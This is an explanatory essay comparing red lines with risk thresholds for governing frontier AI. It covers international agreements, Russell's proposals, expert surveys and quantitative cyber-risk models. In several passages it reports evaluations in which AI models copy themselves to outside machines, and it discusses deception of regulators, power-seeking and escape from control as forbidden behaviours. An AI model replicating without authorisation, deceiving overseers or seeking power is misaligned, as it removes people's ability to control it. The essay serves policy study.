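# Red lines or acceptable-risk thresholds for frontier AI

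## How does a red line differ from a risk threshold?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many researchers and governments fear that these models could help people build biological weapons or attack critical computer systems, or that the models could escape human control. Supporters of red lines want to forbid certain uses, behaviours or capabilities outright, regardless of a developer's safeguards. Supporters of risk thresholds would instead let development continue while the estimated risk stays below a set level or adequate safeguards are in place. Safeguards, which many documents call mitigations, are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm.

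The set of models that any such limit covers changes as the frontier moves. In 2023 governments defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), noted that they had dropped the word "today's" a year later. The paper gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, but newer models have long since surpassed all three. An ability that only frontier models have now may well appear in ordinary ones later.

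### Four kinds of limit

People use these terms loosely. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides a helpful set of definitions. It reports a survey of 166 experts that GovAI ran with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The experts received a table of terms before giving their opinions. The version below adds a column showing whether a developer can earn permission to continue by adding safeguards, which is where the two camps disagree.

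| Limit | What it measures | What follows above it | Can safeguards earn permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Amount of computation in training | Extra scrutiny | Does not arise, since the limit forbids nothing |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Stated safeguards become a condition of further work | Yes |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | The developer must lower the risk | Yes, if the estimate falls below the limit |
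| Red line | Whether a use, behaviour, capability or kind of development is on the forbidden list | Stop | No |

A compute threshold is a set number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, a developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, set a threshold of 10²⁶ and required companies to notify the government and report the results of safety tests. Developers can forecast training compute early, so it is a convenient first filter. Koessler and colleagues would not use it to decide whether a risky project may go ahead, because compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a rough proxy for harm.

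To apply a capability threshold, developers run model evaluations, tests of what a model can do in areas such as biology or hacking. They may continue work if the model scores below the threshold or if adequate safeguards are in place. Schuett and colleagues warn that practitioners use the term "capability threshold" differently. Some include the safeguards in the threshold, while others mean only the capability and treat safeguards as the response to it. Under either definition, a developer with good enough safeguards may continue.

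A risk threshold concerns the harm itself. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a given system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The developer estimates the risk and, if it exceeds the limit, adds safeguards and estimates again. A regulator could set several such limits, with a top tier where risk is unacceptable under any circumstances. Even this top tier differs from a red line, because a safeguard that lowers the estimate enough takes the system out of the tier.

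Schuett and colleagues define red lines as "unacceptable model capabilities regardless of mitigations", though they note that no definition is universally accepted. Their definition covers only capabilities, and it fits poorly with their general definition of a threshold as a point above which additional mitigations become necessary. The campaign for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement, uses the term for prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society, one of the groups that launched the appeal, describes red lines as enforceable boundaries around applications, capabilities and behaviours. All three definitions treat a red line as a firm limit, but they differ on whether it applies to capabilities, uses, behaviours or some combination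 of these.

### Uses, behaviours and development itself

A red line on uses of AI restricts what people may do with a system. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, penalises anyone who uses an AI system to watch a crowd, but may leave the system technically able to do so. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors expected governments to enforce such bans like other rules on human conduct, typically with penalties after a violation.

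A red line on behaviour restricts what an AI system may do, and therefore how its designer may build it. For example, an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf) must not conduct improper surveillance through webcams, even to help with a legitimate request. For harms of this kind, Russell and co-authors would add requirements before release, such as licensing or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use).

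Red lines on behaviour are easily confused with red lines on capability. The World Economic Forum list includes a rule that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. The corresponding example in the *Global Call* would prohibit the development and deployment of systems *capable* of replicating themselves without explicit human authorisation. A model that could copy itself but never did would comply with the first rule and break the second. The capability rule is much stricter, and it is the one that conflicts directly with capability thresholds.

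Self-copying is a popular example of a red line partly because a tester can recognise it. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, campaigners contrasted it with "power-seeking". It can be unclear whether a system that gathers more computing power to finish a harmless task has unduly increased its influence. Copying has a smaller grey area because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

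Some red lines apply to development itself. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". This red line could therefore be lifted, but not by a single developer declaring its own safeguards adequate.

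### One model, four limits

One example is a model that can copy itself to outside computers without permission. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests four parts of this ability: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's hands, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running. Five frontier models succeeded at many components but posed no credible threat of self-replication. That finding is out of date, because *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) records a rise in success from 6% to 81% within a year, between two versions of Anthropic's Opus model. In October 2026, Anthropic said that small models may be months away from being able to do this on small devices (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

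A compute threshold applies to a model only if its training used enough computation, and it then requires the developer to examine the model more closely. It does not measure whether the model can copy itself. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, or weights, could replicate but struggled to complete the whole process. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A 30-billion-parameter model would therefore reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations only after about 55 trillion tokens. A developer who used fewer would stay under the threshold regardless of what the model could do.

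Under a capability threshold, the developer tests a model for a dangerous capability and applies safeguards if the model has it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The paper lists autonomous replication among the capabilities that companies watch for, and securing the model's weights and restricting deployment as their responses. Once those safeguards are in place, the developer continues work on the model even though it can still copy itself.

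Applying a risk threshold requires estimating the probability of a specific harm, such as a copy of the model escaping and doing a billion dollars of damage within a year. That probability depends on what the model is able to do, whether it ever tries to escape, how well outside computers resist, and how quickly defenders find and delete the copies. If the limit is one chance in 10,000 a year and the estimate is one in 1,000, the developer needs safeguards that cut the risk tenfold. But if honest estimates range from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the developer can't tell whether the risk exceeds the limit.

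Under a red line on self-replication, a developer must stop if its model has the capability, even if better security would lower the risk. This removes the need to estimate a probability, but someone must still test for the capability and decide what counts as having it. Reuters reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from end to end in Anthropic's simplified tests, which left out some security steps. If a simplified test is enough, these models have already crossed the line; otherwise, regulators have to say how realistic a test must be.

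### From Bletchley to the calls for red lines

International agreement on frontier AI began with a declaration that set no risk thresholds and drew no red lines. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted it on 1 November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories resolved to build "risk-based policies", each according to its own circumstances.

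Scientists were quicker to propose prohibitions. In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators about any of the other four.

Two months later, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments and companies chose thresholds instead. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments, and the number later reached 20. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be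 deemed intolerable". A company would continue development and deployment only if it assessed that the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below them.

Because of the words "unless adequately mitigated", a company that reaches its threshold may carry on once its safeguards are good enough. Without that condition, the threshold would be close to a red line, since the company would name a severe risk and treat it as intolerable. The last-resort promise is conditional in the same way, because it applies only where safeguards fail. The company also makes most of the judgments. It sets the thresholds, with input from governments and others, and may define them by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards already in place or the setting in which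 people use the model. It then assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough.

The Seoul promise is therefore an if-then commitment, yet many people call it a red line. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described 27 nations and the EU setting "red lines on AI risk", although the ministers had spoken of risks that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". The *Global Call*, which campaigners addressed to governments in September 2025, cited the Seoul Commitments as a precedent and quoted the conditional clause in full. It also cited an OpenAI rule to halt development of models with critical cyber abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *AI red lines: a research agenda* (2025), from the French Center for AI Safety, which co-leads the campaign, treats similar company rules as red lines that need common, stricter definitions.

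This reading has some merit. As long as nobody has an adequate safeguard against some capability, an if-then commitment and a red line both require a developer to stop. The campaigners also want governments to build on the companies' promises, and do not present those promises as sufficient. But once a developer announces that its safeguards are adequate, the if-then commitment lets it proceed, while the red line still requires it to stop. A company under commercial pressure may make that announcement early.

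### Proceeding without a reliable estimate

The practical dispute is over whether a developer may proceed when nobody can estimate the risk well. Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates highly unreliable, so they conclude that the estimates should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should for now rely mainly on capability thresholds. The experts in the OECD survey were, on average, exactly neutral about a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold. Under a risk-threshold approach, the lack of a reliable estimate is a reason for caution and more testing, but the company may still go ahead.

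*Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* summarises an expert meeting in Paris. Some participants said that numerical risk estimates are missing because frontier models are new, keep changing, have little accident history and serve many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That is a good reason to start work on estimates, but it doesn't give developers any to use this year.

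Advocates of red lines put the burden of proof on the developer. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* asks developers to demonstrate convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, campaigners argued that developers who cannot show this "must go back to the drawing board". They added that the makers of today's large language models probably cannot show it, because the models' inner workings are opaque and determined users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. Applied literally, this rule would keep most current language models off the market until someone learned to build them differently, whereas Koessler and colleagues would allow many of the same models on the basis of capability tests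 and safeguards.

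## Why forbid some AI outright, and what do critics say?

The best-known attempt to turn red lines into international law began at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its organisers are the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at UC Berkeley. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as signatories. The people included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and a few people from companies the rules would bind, such as Anthropic's chief information security officer. The campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, now lists more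 than 300 people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 90 organisations.

The signatories' only demand is that governments reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no specific line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, which made the appeal easy to sign. The campaign offers sample prohibitions, but signing the appeal doesn't commit anyone to them. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, is a signatory, although that model's self-copying in Anthropic's tests might violate one of the samples.

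There are ten samples, six on uses of AI and four on the behaviour of AI systems. Half of them contain a condition.

| Sample prohibition | Kind | Condition in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI authority over nuclear launch | Use | None |
| Weapons that kill people | Use | Only without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | None |
| Posing as a human | Use | Only if the system does not disclose that it is AI |
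| Child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Use | None |
| Persuasion beyond the level of human experts | Use | Only if someone uses it to manipulate large populations |
| Releasing agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Only if the release is "uncontrolled" |
| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | None |
| Ability to self-replicate or significantly self-improve | Behaviour | Only without explicit human authorisation |
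| Systems that nobody can shut down at once after losing control of them | Behaviour | None |

The five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024 are narrower. All five concern what an AI system does, such as copying itself or seeking power, so the list leaves out surveillance and impersonation. The scientists showed that experts from rival countries can agree on red lines, though they could not bind their governments. Supporters read the list differently. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) plots capability against safety and places the Beijing red lines in the region where capability is too far ahead of safety. On that reading, a system could leave the forbidden region if its safety improved enough, and the red line would work like a capability threshold.

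### Russell's burden of proof

Russell, who co-convened the Beijing dialogues, argued more fully for prohibition in testimony to the US Senate (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He began by saying that large language models are opaque, since developers train them through quintillions of small random adjustments. Because the models learn by imitating people, they may acquire human goals, such as persuading others, and Russell saw no way to find out which ones they have acquired.

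Russell concluded that two familiar kinds of regulation would not work yet. Regulators can't forbid exactly the systems that threaten human survival, because nobody knows how to describe them. They also can't require an approved design, as they can with standard nuclear plants, because no design for a language model comes with reasonable guarantees. Russell compared current methods for making models safer after training to reactors that leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently.

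Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, gave a short list of things that no acceptable system may do: replicate itself, break into other computer systems, divulge classified information relevant to national security, or defame real people. Before release, a developer would have to prove to a regulator that its system will not do these things. If the system later did one of them, the developer would have to withdraw it immediately and, as Fortune (2023) reported, pay a fine of 10% of annual revenue.

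Defamation is a useful test even though it is far less dangerous than self-replication, because a developer that can't stop its model from defaming people has little basis for claiming to control it. Russell called these requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety, and expected them to push companies into research on predictable and controllable systems.

Many developers would say they don't know how to supply such a proof. Russell's response was "If that's not possible, so be it." Makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines may not sell them without showing that they meet safety criteria. Tech Defused reports that Russell has since argued that if AI companies' chief executives are right to warn that superhuman AI has a meaningful probability of causing human extinction, governments should license it as they license reactors and aircraft.

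The nuclear comparison is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but a weaker one for absolute prohibitions. Nuclear regulators set a risk threshold: they ask the operator to show that serious accidents are sufficiently unlikely, not that they can never happen. Russell seems to accept such thresholds for some harms, and told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". He therefore combines absolute bans on a few recognisable behaviours with risk limits elsewhere.

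### Irreversible harm, poor estimates and rival states

One argument for red lines is that some mistakes can't be undone. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and regulators tighten the rules. If a self-replicating model spreads across the world's computers, or someone releases an engineered virus, there may be no chance to apply the lesson. But a regulator could also guard against irreversible harm by setting a very strict threshold, such as one chance in a billion. The argument favours a ban only if nobody can show that the risk is that low.

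Delay also means waiting longer for AI's benefits. In his testimony, Russell estimated the value of general-purpose AI at about 14 quadrillion dollars, assuming it would raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living. Anyone who weighs that sum against a small chance of extinction is already reasoning in terms of acceptable risk. Supporters of red lines reject this trade-off for the worst harms.

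Supporters of red lines also argue that current risk estimates are too poor to justify letting a developer proceed. That is a good reason to prefer a rule that doesn't depend on estimates, provided that regulators can draw the line in the right place. Russell conceded that nobody can yet identify the class of systems whose further development could lead to an existential risk. Regulators who can't estimate the danger often won't know where to draw the line, and may forbid harmless models or permit dangerous ones. This problem is smaller when the rule forbids an act that testers can observe, such as a model copying itself.

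A fixed line may also be harder to bargain away. A company under commercial pressure can lower its risk estimate slightly, and few outsiders could tell whether it did so honestly. A model that has copied itself is harder to explain away. In an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a former researcher at a frontier AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Governments and companies can still bargain over the definitions. Participants at a meeting of 76 experts that The Future Society held in London in December 2025 expected them to cite national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

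Supporters believe rivals will agree on red lines more easily than on other rules, because even hostile governments want to avoid a shared disaster. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign points to the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons, which Cold War enemies negotiated, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. AI companies may want such a deal too. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell said that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did. An agreed risk threshold could also solve that problem, but governments would first need a common method of estimating risk, whereas for a red line they need to agree only on what they won't tolerate and how to recognise it.

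The campaigners have some evidence of such agreement. They report that the same six concerns came up independently at each of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But people who attend workshops on red lines probably favour them already, and it is much easier to agree that loss of control is unacceptable than on which system to switch off.

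### Vague lines and conditional ones

Soon after the launch, a critic who favours AI regulation complained online that the appeal amounted to a request for good governance, because its sample prohibitions described bad outcomes without naming a clear event that would trigger a response. A ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population would sound just as firm, but a regulator would have nothing to check. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French Center for AI Safety and one of the campaign's two lead organisers, replied that including a specific red line would probably have made the project fail. Even the core team was unsure about the wording, which Segerie wanted negotiators to settle. Segerie added that a limit can be arbitrary and still useful, such as the maximum yearly probability of catastrophe for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The point about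 arbitrary limits is sound, but the example is a risk threshold rather than a red line.

The sample red lines have become more specific. The one on cyberattacks now covers, at a minimum, systems that can autonomously carry out an entire attack on well-defended critical infrastructure and systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A tester could check the first condition by staging an attack, but to apply the second, regulators would have to debate whose repairs count and how far behind they must fall.

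Some of the 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 saw a drawback to precise red lines. They discussed a red line on AI that automates AI research, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which each system designs a better successor. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. A score on a coding test is easy to check but may be weak evidence of runaway improvement. A ban on "self-improvement" is closer to the concern but hard to apply, because ordinary programming tools already optimise software automatically. Another researcher feared that a line could be drawn so early that it blocks useful work, or too late to be useful.

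The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how much AI research a company has automated. The 182 people invited were not chosen at random, so the interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many hold each view. Transparency would give governments better information, but governments would still have to decide which findings should make a company stop.

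Lists of prohibitions may also never be complete. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that rules against particular outputs need a separate entry for every dangerous substance, wording and context, so rule-makers keep adding entries after something has gone wrong. This is a serious problem for detailed rules about chatbot answers, but it matters less for a general ban on helping people build biological weapons. Such a ban also covers methods nobody thought to list, although someone must then judge whether it applies to each new case.

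Exceptions are a more serious weakness, because they can make a red line as conditional as the thresholds it is supposed to replace. The Beijing scientists would forbid AI systems to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval", and the corresponding example in the Global Call has a similar exception. Neither specifies who must approve, so a developer's own engineer could do it. This is reasonable for copying, because companies routinely install their models on new servers and the danger comes from copies that nobody authorised. Approval does much less to make self-improvement safe. A company could authorise a model to design its successor, lose the ability to understand the result, and still comply with the rule. To make the ban on self-improvement a real red line, governments would have to remove the exception or give the decision to someone other than the developer.

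### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as quickly as possible, object that bans would block its benefits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of this argument. He agrees that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. An absolute ban makes the loss of benefits worse, because a developer can't regain them by adding safeguards. For example, banning a model because it knows enough biology to help design a pathogen may also prevent it from helping to design a vaccine.

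Defenders of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, fear that bans would concentrate power in a few large companies. Russell's proposal gives them reason to worry, because it would require every copy of an open model to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. Russell also observed that users can trivially remove the existing guardrails from open models, and they could presumably remove the shutdown code too. Developers might then have to keep their weights private to comply. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought that enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

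Other critics suspect AI companies' motives. Muldowney (2026), in *AI apocalypse now?*, reports the view that these companies warn of catastrophe to shape their own regulation, and argues that such warnings obscure the harm AI already does. The second criticism applies only partly to the Global Call, whose examples include mass surveillance and child abuse material.

How a restriction affects the balance of power depends on whether governments ban a technology or license it. A licence allows approved companies to have something that others may not. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which campaigners cite as a precedent, has a similar effect because it recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. A ban that applied equally to governments and the largest companies would give nobody this advantage. Several researchers told Field and colleagues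 that whoever first automates AI research might gain a permanent lead, so a ban could even prevent a concentration of power.

Russell's proposal is closer to a licensing requirement. He argued that licensing need not be onerous, noting that American restaurants need about ten kinds of permit, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. But unlike restaurant owners, who know how to get their permits, AI developers do not yet know how to prove that a language model will never defame anyone.

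### Are uses easier to forbid than capabilities?

Most existing prohibitions concern uses of AI. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) lists practices banned by Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Some of the act's bans apply only to certain settings or methods, such as those on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and on predictive policing based solely on profiling. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule has no exceptions, but it is a political statement without inspections. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons remain unfinished, and some of The Future Society's experts feared that the talks would end in stalemate or a weakened rule. Neither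 nuclear power gave up much by keeping humans in charge of a launch, whereas autonomous weapons could give an advantage in ordinary combat. A rule requiring "meaningful human control" is also hard to check, because an officer may approve a machine's targets without really considering them.

Forbidding a use of AI is generally easier than forbidding a product. If a government bans social scoring, a court can punish the offender, and the technology remains available for other purposes. Such a ban works poorly if the offender is anonymous, if the AI system acts without instructions, or if the harm is too great for later punishment to matter. In those cases governments may have to forbid the product itself. Randolph and Rotenberg note that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths. Lawn darts had no important use, though, whereas a general-purpose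 AI model has thousands, and the knowledge behind a dangerous capability often supports several of them.

Proposals to ban superintelligence go furthest because they would forbid a kind of development before anyone knows exactly what it would produce. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would allow its ban to be lifted with scientific consensus and public support, and Russell described a similar condition for human-level AI in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI also campaign to halt superintelligence development. Such calls grew louder in November 2026, when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" (Wilkins (2026), in *Urgent Calls To Halt AI Race Grow As Meta Chief Warns*). A regulator can't wait until a system tests as superintelligent, because it would already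 exist by then. The ban would have to cover earlier systems or the methods and computing power used to build them, and governments would need to agree on how early to stop.

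## Can an acceptable level of risk be set and measured?

Regulators in other industries let companies operate dangerous machines as long as the chance of an accident stays below a set figure. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year, a failure at exactly that limit would occur about once every ten years.

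The UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, the operator must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In all four, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove that their products comply. The agencies' methods differ. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 a year, while the British regulator relies less on figures and more on its judgment of whether each plant has made risks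 "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

AI regulators can't simply copy a figure from these industries, because the figures vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits on the annual probability ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators appear to have borrowed their limits from each other, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

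### From a limit on harm to a test of capability

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold for AI. A developer can use it directly, by comparing each new model's estimated risk with the threshold, or indirectly, to decide where to set its capability thresholds. The indirect use requires a risk model, which maps the steps that lead from a model's abilities to actual harm. With it, the developer works out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the risk threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Koessler and colleagues prefer the indirect use because the developer then mostly needs to test capabilities.

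A limit on harm has advantages over a capability threshold that a company picks by intuition. It measures different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so a company can notice if it tolerates far more risk from biology than from hacking. A company that sets its limit in advance also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The limit also leaves developers free to look for cheaper or better safeguards.

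Even so, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds only to inform decisions, because risk estimates are so unreliable. This is partly because companies know their models, while governments know more about potential attackers. A strict rule would also reward low estimates. To make manipulation harder, a regulator could ask separate assessors to judge each stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. If the combined estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or notify a regulator with the power to veto the release of the model.

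The weakness of this advice is that a company can set aside a threshold that only informs its decisions. Koessler and colleagues would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate, and companies will often believe that both are true.

Developers also have to decide what to compare their model with. For existing dangers such as cybercrime, it makes sense to count only the risk that AI adds. But if each company compares its new model with rival models already on the market, every release may seem to add little risk even as the total keeps rising. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" problem in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and note that developers currently use many different baselines.

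### SaferAI's case for numbers

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, wants to measure risk itself. A company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI criticises capability thresholds such as OpenAI's, which refers to "meaningful" assistance to novices trying to create biological or chemical threats. Companies can interpret such words differently or revise them when they become inconvenient. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly finds the phrase "meaningful uplift" too vague for consistent enforcement.

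SaferAI answers the objection that AI risk is too uncertain to quantify by citing a precedent from nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the catastrophic failures that regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such faults.

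*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that SaferAI has built. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated these quantities without AI, then estimated how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve problems of a given difficulty from two standard hacking tests. The estimates are ranges, and a computer simulation combines them into a range for the total yearly damage.

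In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. This estimation process took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of experts. On the ransomware scenario, the language models gave similar probabilities to the experts but often lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers.

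Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. SaferAI has not checked the models against real incidents, and the models assume that defences stay the same as AI improves and that the four quantities are independent. A critic who commented on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* pointed out that the number of attacks could rise sharply if an attack became very profitable, and preferred asking experts directly for the total damage because they could account for such effects. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that the breakdown into four quantities shows where they disagree, but conceded that it had not compared the two approaches. The breakdown is probably more useful to a regulator who has to check a company's reasoning, even if it is no more accurate.

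Others are trying similar methods. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update with new evidence. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, GovAI asked experts about worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. The experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the AI capability was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

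### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 50 attempts a year at a cyberattack that would cause a billion dollars of damage. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and with a new AI model 0.3% would. The model therefore adds 50 × 0.2% = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. If the regulator's limit is 0.01 a year, or one every hundred years, the developer needs safeguards that remove 90% of the increase.

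Now suppose that there are really 150 attempts a year.

| Successful attacks per year | 50 attempts | 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| With AI, no safeguards | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Increase due to AI | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Increase that remains after 90% safeguards | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Limit on the increase | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The same safeguards now leave three times the permitted risk, although the AI model and its test results have not changed. The developer would have to remove about 97% of the increase to comply. It could have allowed for this error by aiming for a third of the limit, but only if it had some idea of how wrong its estimate might be.

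Whoever sets a capability threshold by deciding that a certain level of hacking ability is safe also assumes how many people will misuse it, usually without writing the assumption down. In a risk model, the number is written down, so an intelligence agency that knows of more attackers can correct it.

### What experts support

The survey by Schuett and colleagues suggests that experts want several kinds of limit at once. Of the 379 people invited in 2024, 166 took part. They rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Average support was 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds, 1.01 for red lines and 0.28 for compute thresholds. The first three scores are too close to show a preference. Respondents also supported keeping risks between the acceptable and unacceptable levels "as low as reasonably practicable" (the ALARP principle), with an average score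 of 0.90.

Respondents were more worried that companies may downplay risks to stay within the limits (a score of 1.44) than about the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23). They strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

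These results are only a rough guide to expert opinion. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and its wording may have implied that they were. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's own expert network. All questions were optional, and some of the last ones received only about 112 answers. The answers are also two years old, and AI models have become far more capable since then.

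### Who sets the level under current rules?

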